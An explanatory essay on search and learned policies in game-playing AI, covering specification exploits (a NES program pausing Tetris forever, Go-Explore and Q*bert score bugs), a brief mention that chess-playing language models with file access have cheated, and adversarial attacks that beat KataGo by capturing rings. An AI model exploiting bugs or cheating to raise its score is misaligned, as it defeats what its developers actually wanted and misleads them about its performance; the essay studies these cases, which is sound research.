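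The developers hoped the search would use this prediction to take shorter routes to a win, and that training games played this way would teach the network to stop shuffling even when the search did not use the new output. The preference for short wins has a threshold, so it matters mainly once the result is fairly clear. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* records that version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the transition gradual. This limits the risk that Leela will choose a quick win over a safer one while the game is still in doubt.

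### The program that paused Tetris

Board games have short, well-tested rules, which leave little room for exploits. Video games have far more complicated rules, including many that their programmers never intended. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that searches ahead in games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Murphy published the paper on April Fools' Day in the proceedings of a joke conference, but the program is real.

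Murphy's program derives its objective for each game from a short recording of a person playing, instead of using one Murphy wrote. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, which hold facts such as the score, the level and the character's position. Murphy assumed that winning means making some of these numbers go up, so the program looks for groups of bytes that tend to increase during the recording. It compares the bytes in each group in order of importance, as a dictionary compares letters, so going from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1 counts as progress even though the level number falls. It collects many such orderings and gives more weight to those whose values rise most from the start of the recording to the end.

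To play, the program uses an emulator, which is software that imitates the console exactly and can save and restore the state of a game. The search works as follows:

1. It keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses lasting between about one and thirteen seconds. Most consist of short pieces of the human recording.
2. It takes the first sixth of a second of each future as a candidate for what to do next.
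3. It tries each candidate in the emulator, then plays out all the futures from the resulting state and checks how far the chosen bytes have risen.
4. It commits to the candidate that leads to the best futures, replaces the worst futures and repeats the process.

On a fast desktop computer of the time, sixteen seconds of play took about an hour to compute.

In Super Mario Bros., the program usually avoided enemies and cleared the first level every time. It also used a bug in how the game detects landings. Mario kills a Goomba, a walking mushroom, by landing on it, but the game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a landing, even if the Goomba is above him. In one scene, Mario bounced off one Goomba towards the feet of another, started to fall just before they touched, and killed the second one from below. The extra bounce took him up to a platform he could not otherwise have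 reached.

In Tetris, the player arranges falling blocks into complete rows, and the game ends when the blocks reach the top. Placing a block earns a few points, so the program stacked blocks as fast as it could and never completed a row. Just before the last block would have ended the game, it pressed Start to pause and never resumed.

The program had no concept of pausing. It could press Start because Murphy had pressed it in his recording to get through the menus. Once every other future ended in a loss, pausing gave the best memory values available. Murphy suggests, when discussing another game, that pausing may even count as slight progress, because bytes such as the music position keep increasing.

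That other game was Bubble Bobble, where the program used the pause more skilfully. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, while its search discarded bad futures and generated new ones. When the search found a good one, the program resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

Indifference and exploits can be hard to tell apart. At the start of world 1-3, Mario jumped straight into an easily avoidable pit. Murphy thinks this was the best future the program had found. Dying sent Mario back only one screen, and the learned objective did not include how many lives he had left.

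Murphy also changed the program's behaviour by correcting its objective. In world 1-2, Mario climbed onto a ledge to collect coins and stayed there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends on the problem and extended the search to reconsider earlier moves, but this didn't help. He then noticed an error in how the objective weighted its orderings. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level on the first attempt.

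People rarely publish the cases where nothing odd happened, so it is hard to tell how common exploits are. Murphy's paper helps because it covers every game he tried. In three of the seven, the program clearly exploited a bug or the pause button. Seven games are too few for a reliable rate, and the program failed at several of them for ordinary reasons. In a karate game, for example, winning means lowering the opponent's health, but the program could only follow numbers that went up.

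### Exploits that come from training

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) used a different kind of search on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions to earn the next reward. In its first phase, Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, along with saved emulator states. It repeatedly picks a situation, restores it, and takes random actions for 100 steps. If these lead somewhere new, or reach a known situation with a higher score, it updates the archive. Only the second phase uses a neural network, training a policy on the best action sequences from the first.

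The last room of each level contains gems worth 1,000 points each, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a short time. A little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", lets a player who performs a particular sequence of actions stay in the room indefinitely while new gems appear. Go-Explore solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those its highest-scoring sequence used the bug.

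The agent found the bug through random actions and kept the sequences that used it because they scored higher. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these sequences before training the policy so that the bug would not inflate their results.

A later version of Go-Explore used a trained policy during exploration. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that this policy learned to sacrifice lives, either to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance faster, because losing a life carried no penalty. As a result, the policy often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a bug in the emulator prevented it from advancing to the next level. The researchers solved this by ending each training game at the first death.

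*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) gives a more extreme case, in which the agent doesn't search at all while it plays. The paper uses an evolution strategy to train networks to play Atari games. In each round, the strategy makes 798 copies of the current network, randomly changes each copy's parameters and runs every copy on the game. It then combines the changes from the 50 highest-scoring copies, with more weight on the best, to produce the next network. The finished network takes the screen as input and selects the action with the highest output, so it is an amortised policy.

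In Q\*bert, the player jumps around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours to complete each level. One network finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons that Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the platforms began to blink, the game didn't move on to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million points.

In another solution, the player repeatedly jumped off the edge to its death when an enemy was beside it, luring the enemy into following. Killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, which let the player repeat the jump.

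### Does an exploit show that an agent searches?

The Q\*bert network found an exploit without examining possible futures during play, so an exploit alone doesn't show that an agent searches. As with Murphy's program and Go-Explore, a process tried many behaviours and kept those that scored well. For the Q\*bert network, that process was an evolution strategy that compared whole networks during training. An exploit is therefore evidence that something optimised the written score, but it doesn't show when the optimisation happened.

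The absence of an exploit is also weak evidence. Ecoffet and colleagues note that a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge, even when it can plan in the emulator itself, because there are too many states to explore. A program that never earns its first points will never reach the treasure room, even if it would use the bug there.

We can learn more from how an agent uses an exploit. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the Q\*bert network in 30 games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, it got a low score in 22 of them. We would expect this if the network had learned a response that works from some situations but couldn't check whether it would work from the current one. The low scores don't prove this, because a search with too few simulations or a poor model can also be unreliable.

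A better test would add a new bug after training. Suppose a modified version of Q\*bert awarded a million points for jumping back and forth between two platforms three times. A program like Murphy's, with the modified game in its emulator, would use the bug as soon as one of the futures it simulated included those jumps. The trained network would use it only if it already tended to jump that way. If an agent reliably used new bugs without further training, that would be good evidence that it compares futures when it acts.

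### Why AlphaZero never upsets the board

AlphaZero's objective rewards winning and doesn't forbid cheating, such as bribing the opponent or knocking over the pieces. Arbital points out that a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board still knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. This prediction is correct, but it doesn't follow from the program's goal.

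AlphaZero can't act outside the game, because each branch of its search tree is a legal move and its output is one of those moves. Training doesn't add other options. For instance, the random noise that makes KataGo more likely to try unlikely moves applies only to legal ones. AlphaZero's search can find a sacrifice that nobody expected, but no sequence of chess moves could bribe an opponent.

The other reason is that AlphaZero's model contains only the game. It works out what follows each move from the rules, which cover pieces and squares but not the opponent's mood or the computer's power supply. If someone added a button that tipped over the board, the search could not predict what pressing it would do. MuZero learns its model, and its search can include illegal moves deep in the tree, but it learns from ordinary games, in which nothing outside the game affects the result.

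A single button was enough to widen these limits for Murphy's program. The program had an exact model of the whole console, including the pause function, and it could press Start. Murphy was reluctant to ban the button because he wanted a method that worked on any game without special rules. If he had banned it, the program's objective would have favored avoiding a loss at Tetris just as strongly, but the program would have had to let the last block fall instead of pausing.

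Predicting that AlphaZero will only make chess moves therefore requires knowing its options and its model as well as its objective. Arbital adds that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. Even a perfect noughts and crosses player is predictable only if all it can do is mark the grid. Language models that play chess with access to the computer's files can do more than move pieces, and some have cheated.

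## Why can superhuman Go programs be beaten by a strategy amateurs can learn?

The first prediction, that the stronger agent wins, fails most clearly in Go. Players who would have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game can beat it by letting it build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a reliable way to do this by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

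### Training against a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary program against it, using only the adversary's moves as training data. They used this method, which they call victim-play, instead of self-play.

The adversary also searches differently. It simulates the opponent's moves with KataGo's network instead of its own, so it predicts what KataGo in particular is likely to do. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo can do this without seeing the network's weights. To save time, the simulated KataGo normally plays straight from its policy network without searching. This is inaccurate, but it worked well enough.

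The adversary's network started with random parameters and would have lost every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they made the opponent harder, first by using stronger versions of KataGo and then by letting KataGo search more. Training the final adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

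The adversary is bad at Go. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team also beat it. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo at a superhuman setting implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its results against people imply a rating far below KataGo's.

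### Passing too early

The first successful attack depended on the scoring rules. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones could not have survived and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments removed such stones automatically, but only from territory that was provably safe. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The scattered stones stayed on the board, so most of KataGo's area earned no points.

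Some people suggested that KataGo was following human conventions, under which it would have won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under several rule sets, including the one used to score these games, that it received the rules as an input, and that its human-style passing options were switched off. KataGo lost by its written objective. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86.

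This attack is weak evidence about agents that search. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but only 15% when KataGo ran eight simulations per move, and it stopped working at 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues also blocked it with a hand-written rule against passing while the result could still change, but the rule forced KataGo to move in some standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones.

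### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the patched KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness.

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, and the stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe for good, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A ring-shaped group gets no special protection, so players judge it like any other.

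The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker places a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began building the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

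The table shows how often the adversary beat KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is superhuman when it runs more than 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

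The same adversary, without retraining, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still used KataGo as its model of the opponent, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, cyclic attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

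### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions he had selected by hand from the adversary's games. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions of KataGo that searched. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network.

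*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest and tested two other defences. The table compares earlier attacks with attacks retrained against each defended program.

| Defended program | Earlier attack's wins | Retrained attack's wins at 4,096 simulations | Retrained attack's wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
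| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% | 59% | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 2.5% | not given | 78% |

Between the first two rows, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. The attack that had won 65% of games then won only 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attack, which steered KataGo into larger, elongated rings. It needed about a quarter as much additional training as the attack on the December network, so there is no clear sign that attacks were becoming harder to train.

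The December network also had a different weakness. In the "gift attack", KataGo offers two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but its win rate fell quickly with larger searches.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, KataGo. In the defender's rounds, 18% of its games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had met, but this did little to protect it from new ones. A ninth attacker, which it had not trained against, beat it in more than half of the games at 4,096 simulations. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

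The third defence tested whether the network's architecture caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of a group's safety that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. It played at roughly the level of the best humans. The original adversary won a few games against it without retraining, and a retrained one won 78%. Convolution is therefore not the only cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

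Every attack except the gift attack targets rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, Wu says he would put little weight on which variant a particular adversary happens to find. A person who understands one variant can defend against the rest in much the same way. Human attackers can adapt too. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations on his third attempt with the larger rings, and he beat the transformer program at 65,536 simulations.

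Tseng and colleagues' results don't settle whether the KataGo that people use in 2026 is still vulnerable. The newest network they tested is from May 2024. They left out a larger type of network, announced on KataGo's training site that month, because running it would have meant reworking their software. New networks and features were still being added to the site in spring 2025. There is some reason to expect that KataGo is still vulnerable, since each earlier network resisted the attacks it had trained on but lost to a retrained attack. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in the 2026 handicap match are no evidence either way, because he won them with ordinary play.

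### Why doesn't the search find the danger?

KataGo's search can correct a wrong estimate of a ring of stones only if it reaches positions where the error shows, which may require looking ahead almost to the capture.

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions where it had missed its last chance to save the game with 1,600 simulations. It preferred a winning move in five of them with 50,000 simulations, and in eight with 500,000. But an adversary that trains against larger searches learns to set traps that take more moves to play out. On average, the capture came about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance when KataGo used 1,600 simulations, and about 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used 10 million. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

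The selection formula helps explain why such a large search can miss such a short sequence. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning after every continuation, so the priors determine where the simulations go. If the capture needs three moves by the opponent, each with a prior of 1%, and KataGo plays the expected replies, only about one simulation in a million follows the whole line. If the capture needs four such moves, only about one in 100 million does.

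Averaging the network's evaluations across a search doesn't help much, because the errors don't cancel. The network makes the same mistake in nearly every position that contains the ring, so a larger search mostly adds more evaluations with the same error.

The mistake is specific to groups that form a ring. On an 11×11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position that was winning for Black, but their transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 simulations. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's figure fell to 1.7%. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe.

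Self-play may not correct the mistake, because rings are rare in normal games, and when one appears, both players misjudge it in the same way, so neither is likely to attack it. Becoming stronger doesn't necessarily help either. As the transformer program improved during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary. A forerunner of the ring attack was less effective against one very early KataGo network than against later ones, apparently because the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead. A stronger program skips those moves, which makes sense only if it judges the danger correctly.

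### Was KataGo incompetent, or was the prediction wrong?

Defenders of the controller model can reply that it always assumed the agent was competent in the situation at hand. On this view, KataGo was still choosing moves to win but evaluated ring-shaped groups of stones incorrectly, so its loss doesn't show that it had a different objective.

This explanation of these games is convincing because the losses aren't the only evidence for it. KataGo's own estimates predicted a win. Breaking the ring with a single stone can correct the estimate, and training on ring positions changes how KataGo plays them.

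Blaming losses on incompetence is too easy as a general defence of the goal-based model. Because KataGo's objective is written down, an observer can't say that it wanted to lose, but can still conclude after each defeat that it was incompetent in that kind of position. If wins support the model and losses only reveal incompetence, no result can count against the model. Calling the adversary the stronger player because it won has the same flaw.

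Assuming that an AI is competent helps predict its behavior only if someone has measured its competence beforehand. In early 2022, KataGo's results gave strong reason to expect that it would beat a novice-level opponent. That forecast failed because it didn't account for rings of stones, which nobody had yet listed as an exception. An observer can now reasonably predict that KataGo will win unless its opponent knows the ring attack, but that exception comes from studying KataGo's network and games and could not be inferred from its objective.

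A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, concludes from the attack that programs like KataGo are not superhuman. This depends on whether "superhuman" means beating everyone who plays ordinary Go or having no weakness that a person can use. KataGo's rating measures only its strength in ordinary play, but someone relying on the program against a determined opponent needs to know whether it has such a weakness.

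Tseng and colleagues propose three measures that could supply this information in advance:

- **Human robustness.** An all-knowing observer picks moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Every defended program failed, because even amateurs can answer these attacks correctly almost every time.
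- **Training-compute robustness.** This is the least computing needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games. For the May 2024 network, an attack that won 75% of games at 4,096 simulations took about 9% of KataGo's own training computing.
- **Inference-compute robustness.** This is how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as its search grows. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, KataGo's score against the adversary rose from 2.7% to 28% between 4,096 and 10 million simulations, or about 40 Elo points per doubling. Their estimates for an older KataGo network in ordinary play come to nearly 150 points per doubling, although over a lower range of searches.

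The second measure can show that a program is weak but can't prove that it is safe, because there may always be an undiscovered attack that takes less compute. Two new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 simulations, while the ninth attacker won 59%. Testing with only the two new adversaries might have suggested that the defence had worked. Progress in training is also hard to forecast. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against large searches.

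The adversary beat KataGo by running KataGo's own network to forecast its individual moves, which is the kind of prediction the controller model tries to do without. More accurate forecasts helped the adversary play better. Wang and colleagues examined five games that the adversary had lost from winning positions, and in all five it found the right move once its search simulated KataGo's search accurately enough. An opponent who knew only that KataGo plays to win would have expected it to save the ring, and would have had no reason to try the attack.

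## What is lost when the search is switched off?

AlphaGo Zero can play without searching, by choosing the move its network rates most probable. Used this way, the network is an amortised policy. Silver and colleagues entered the network alone in a tournament against the full program and its predecessors. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
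| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Switching off the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, although nobody has checked a forecast that extreme.

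The network alone is still a strong player. Its rating implies an expected score of 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. The original AlphaGo's policy network, which imitated human players, was rated only 1,517 without search. If the two rating scales are comparable, the network that learned from its own program's searches is about 1,500 points stronger than the one that imitated human players, though it is also larger and better designed.

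The loss looks smaller in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. They tested two versions of each network without search. One played the policy's most probable move. The other used the value output to evaluate the position after each legal move once, then played the move with the best result.

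| | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In chess, a search of 400 simulations added between 440 and 693 points. AlphaGo Zero could run thousands of simulations in five seconds, so these figures don't show that search matters less in chess than in Go.

### MuZero in Go and in Atari games

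Schrittwieser and colleagues took trained MuZero networks and varied how long they searched. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as the searches of about 0.1 seconds used in training. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, whose search uses the real rules.

In the 57 Atari games, search made much less difference. The average score rose slightly as the number of simulations per move increased to about 100, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this to mean that the policy had internalised the benefits of search by the end of training.

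The training procedure makes this plausible. Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 30%, and the search then gives it 60% of the visits. Training pushes the 30% towards 60%, and the next search starts from the higher figure. If the network's probabilities eventually match what the search would return, the search adds nothing in positions of that kind. A gap that persists throughout training therefore measures what the network has not learned from the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found a persistent gap in both Ms. Pacman and Go, but it was much larger in Go, where a single stone can change the result of a long sequence.

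The policy could gain those benefits only because a search had produced them. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

Another suggested reason for the small gains in Atari is that MuZero's learned model of those games may be too inaccurate for a longer search to help. If so, the policy might still have plenty to learn from a search with a better model.

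### Does search help more in training or in play?

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested both explanations by studying MuZero's components separately. They used eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three simulated control problems.

During training, MuZero's search produces the move probabilities that the policy network learns to match, which are its training targets. Search also chooses the moves, which determines what situations the network learns from. After training, it chooses the moves in play. Hamrick and colleagues built versions that used search for only some of these purposes. Where they removed full search for the training targets, the version looked one step ahead instead. Where they removed search for choosing moves, it followed its policy network. They scored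 each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full MuZero.

| Where the version used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and in play | 100% |

The two uses of search in training together added almost 44 percentage points, while search during play added fewer than 10. In most tasks, looking only two steps ahead during training produced a policy about as good as looking much further, and even in Go and Sokoban the results were reasonable.

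The medians hide large differences between tasks. Search during play helped a lot only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-jointed pendulum upright. It did not help much in Sokoban, although people usually think of Sokoban as a planning puzzle. The comparison also added search during play last, to a policy that had already learned from searches, so it measures only what search adds beyond that learning. Search guided by a worse policy might have helped more.

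Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with an exact simulator of each task to test whether the model's errors were limiting the search. The median gain over ordinary MuZero was only about 2 percentage points, so in most of these tasks an inaccurate model was not the main reason that search added so little. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with a score that more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the simulator also provided information that a player can't observe, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

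Another experiment fits poorly with the controller model. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every move in turn and ignores the policy's probabilities. Scores fell sharply, even when the search used the exact simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a five-step search evaluates each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This agent did substantially worse than one that followed its policy without comparing actions. So an agent that chooses actions by its estimate of the objective can do worse on that objective than one that just follows a learned policy.

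Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors in the value output. Training games rarely contain positions that follow from moves the policy considers unlikely, so the values of those positions are often wrong, and a search that tries every move will reach them. This supports the idea that a policy network protects the search from bad evaluations. But in Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, both AlphaZero and Leela played better when they chose moves by value alone than when they followed the policy.

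### How much training replaces a search?

If a policy can learn what a search finds, more training should reduce the need for search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much additional training can replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies at many stages of training. He then tested copies on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position in the search tree.

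Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search compute. This held until the search was down to a single node. An agent that needed 225 nodes per move would need about 15 with ten times as much training compute, and about one with a hundred times as much.

Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because he had thought search needed much less compute. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. The training compute budget is therefore much larger, but increasing it by some factor allows the search budget to be cut by a similar factor at the same playing strength.

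*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyses Jones's data, including an agent for which each search node took about 4 million arithmetic operations, so a search of 225 nodes would take about a billion. If the agent's training took 10¹⁶ operations, training it for ten times as long would take another 9 × 10¹⁶ and remove about 14/15 of the search operations on every move. The extra training would reduce total computation only after roughly 100 million moves, so an amortised policy makes sense only if somebody is going to use it very often.

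Researchers can forecast an agent's strength from its training compute or from the size of its search. In the range where agents were still improving, Jones found that ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar regularities for training in Connect Four and Pentago. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fitted a curve to one Hex agent's results with small searches and used it to accurately predict the agent's strength with larger ones. This supports the idea that more search improves results, at least in Hex.

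Jones's trade-off between training and search may not hold in harder games. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for his best agents to match a program that plays perfectly, so a network can learn nearly everything a search would find. Nobody has shown that a network can do this for Go on a full board. Jones also measured strength in games between his own agents, which mostly produce positions like those the agents had trained on.

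### A chess transformer that learned from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues went further and trained a chess program that never searches, during training or in play. Its knowledge still comes from a search, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. They built it as follows:

1. They downloaded 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions.
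2. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 24 years.
3. They trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters. For a given position and move, it predicts which of 128 equal bands, from 0% to 100%, Stockfish's estimate falls into.
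4. To play, the program makes this prediction for every legal move and chooses the move with the highest expected value.

This program still chooses a move by comparing estimates of the objective, so it is not quite a function from position to move. But it gets each estimate from one pass through the network, without working out what would happen next. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks that go straight from a position to Stockfish's preferred move. With the same number of training examples, these were about 250 Elo points weaker than networks that predicted values, probably because the best move alone carries less information than a score for each move.

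The largest transformer reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorised positions can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The transformer also found the complete solution to 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%). Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

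The transformer's rating was much lower against other programs than against people, at 2,299. Stockfish, with the settings that produced the training data, was rated 2,713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do. And people tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on, which exposes the transformer's trouble finishing won games.

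### Winning positions without a plan

In one game, a smaller version of the transformer could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Stockfish's training label for both was a 100% chance of winning, so the network's training didn't favor the faster mate, and it began the slower one. That would still win if the network followed the five-move plan to the end. But it receives only the current position, with no record of the plan it had started, so on its next turn it may begin a different winning plan, and then another. It may keep a winning position this way without ever delivering checkmate.

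The delay is risky because each extra move is another chance to throw away the win. If the program had a 1% chance of doing so on each move, it would still be winning 95% of the time after five moves but only 61% after fifty. Ruoss and colleagues report that the transformer sometimes drew or even lost games in which it had been overwhelmingly ahead.

The 100% label is correct for Stockfish, which reliably finishes won games. The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's chance of winning but then played the rest of the game itself, so the number it maximised overstated its own chances. Leela shuffled in won positions for a similar reason, but it can use its search to check that a move doesn't lose a piece or allow a draw, which the transformer cannot do.

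Repetition causes a related problem. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but a network that receives only the current position has no record of how often it has occurred. Ruoss and colleagues' program therefore checks whether a move would produce a position for the third time and, if so, sets that move's value to 50%. It still can't detect that an opponent is about to force such a draw.

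The researchers added a more substantial safeguard to help the transformer finish games. If the transformer gives each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish agrees, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish prefers. So Stockfish, a search engine, probably helped finish some of the games behind the headline ratings. The safeguard affects only positions that were already won, but that is where the transformer most needed help.

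Strong chess players who reviewed the searchless agent's games found its style aggressive and optimistic. It often sacrificed pieces for long-term pressure. Some of these sacrifices were sound, but others worked only because a human opponent failed to find the best defence. In one game it played a rook sacrifice that Stockfish rated very poorly, and on the next move its own evaluation matched Stockfish's. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

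Some of this optimism may come from choosing the highest of about 30 imperfect estimates. If the errors are random, the network is more likely to have overrated its top move than any of the others. Searching a few steps past that move would often reveal the mistake.

### Stronger networks since 2024

Networks without search have improved since then. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer from the Leela project with more built-in knowledge of how chess pieces move. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of similar size beat their own networks while using less computing. Without searching, the Leela transformer found the only drawing move in a position that depended on a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. Engines often have difficulty with fortresses because the attacker's lack of progress becomes obvious only after many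 moves.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a later Leela network, plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone. Without search, it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. BT4's policy maps a position directly to a move, so it is a fully amortised policy.

Programs that search have kept their lead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, taken from an April 2026 list of chess engines. These ratings aren't comparable with the transformer's 2,895, which comes from games against people on Lichess.

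### Positions unlike the training data

A policy that plays well in ordinary games may still play badly in positions unlike those in its training. Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, is a simple test of this because it keeps the rules and goal of chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' smallest transformer, which has 9 million parameters, fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Chess960. They did not report a Chess960 rating for their largest transformer.

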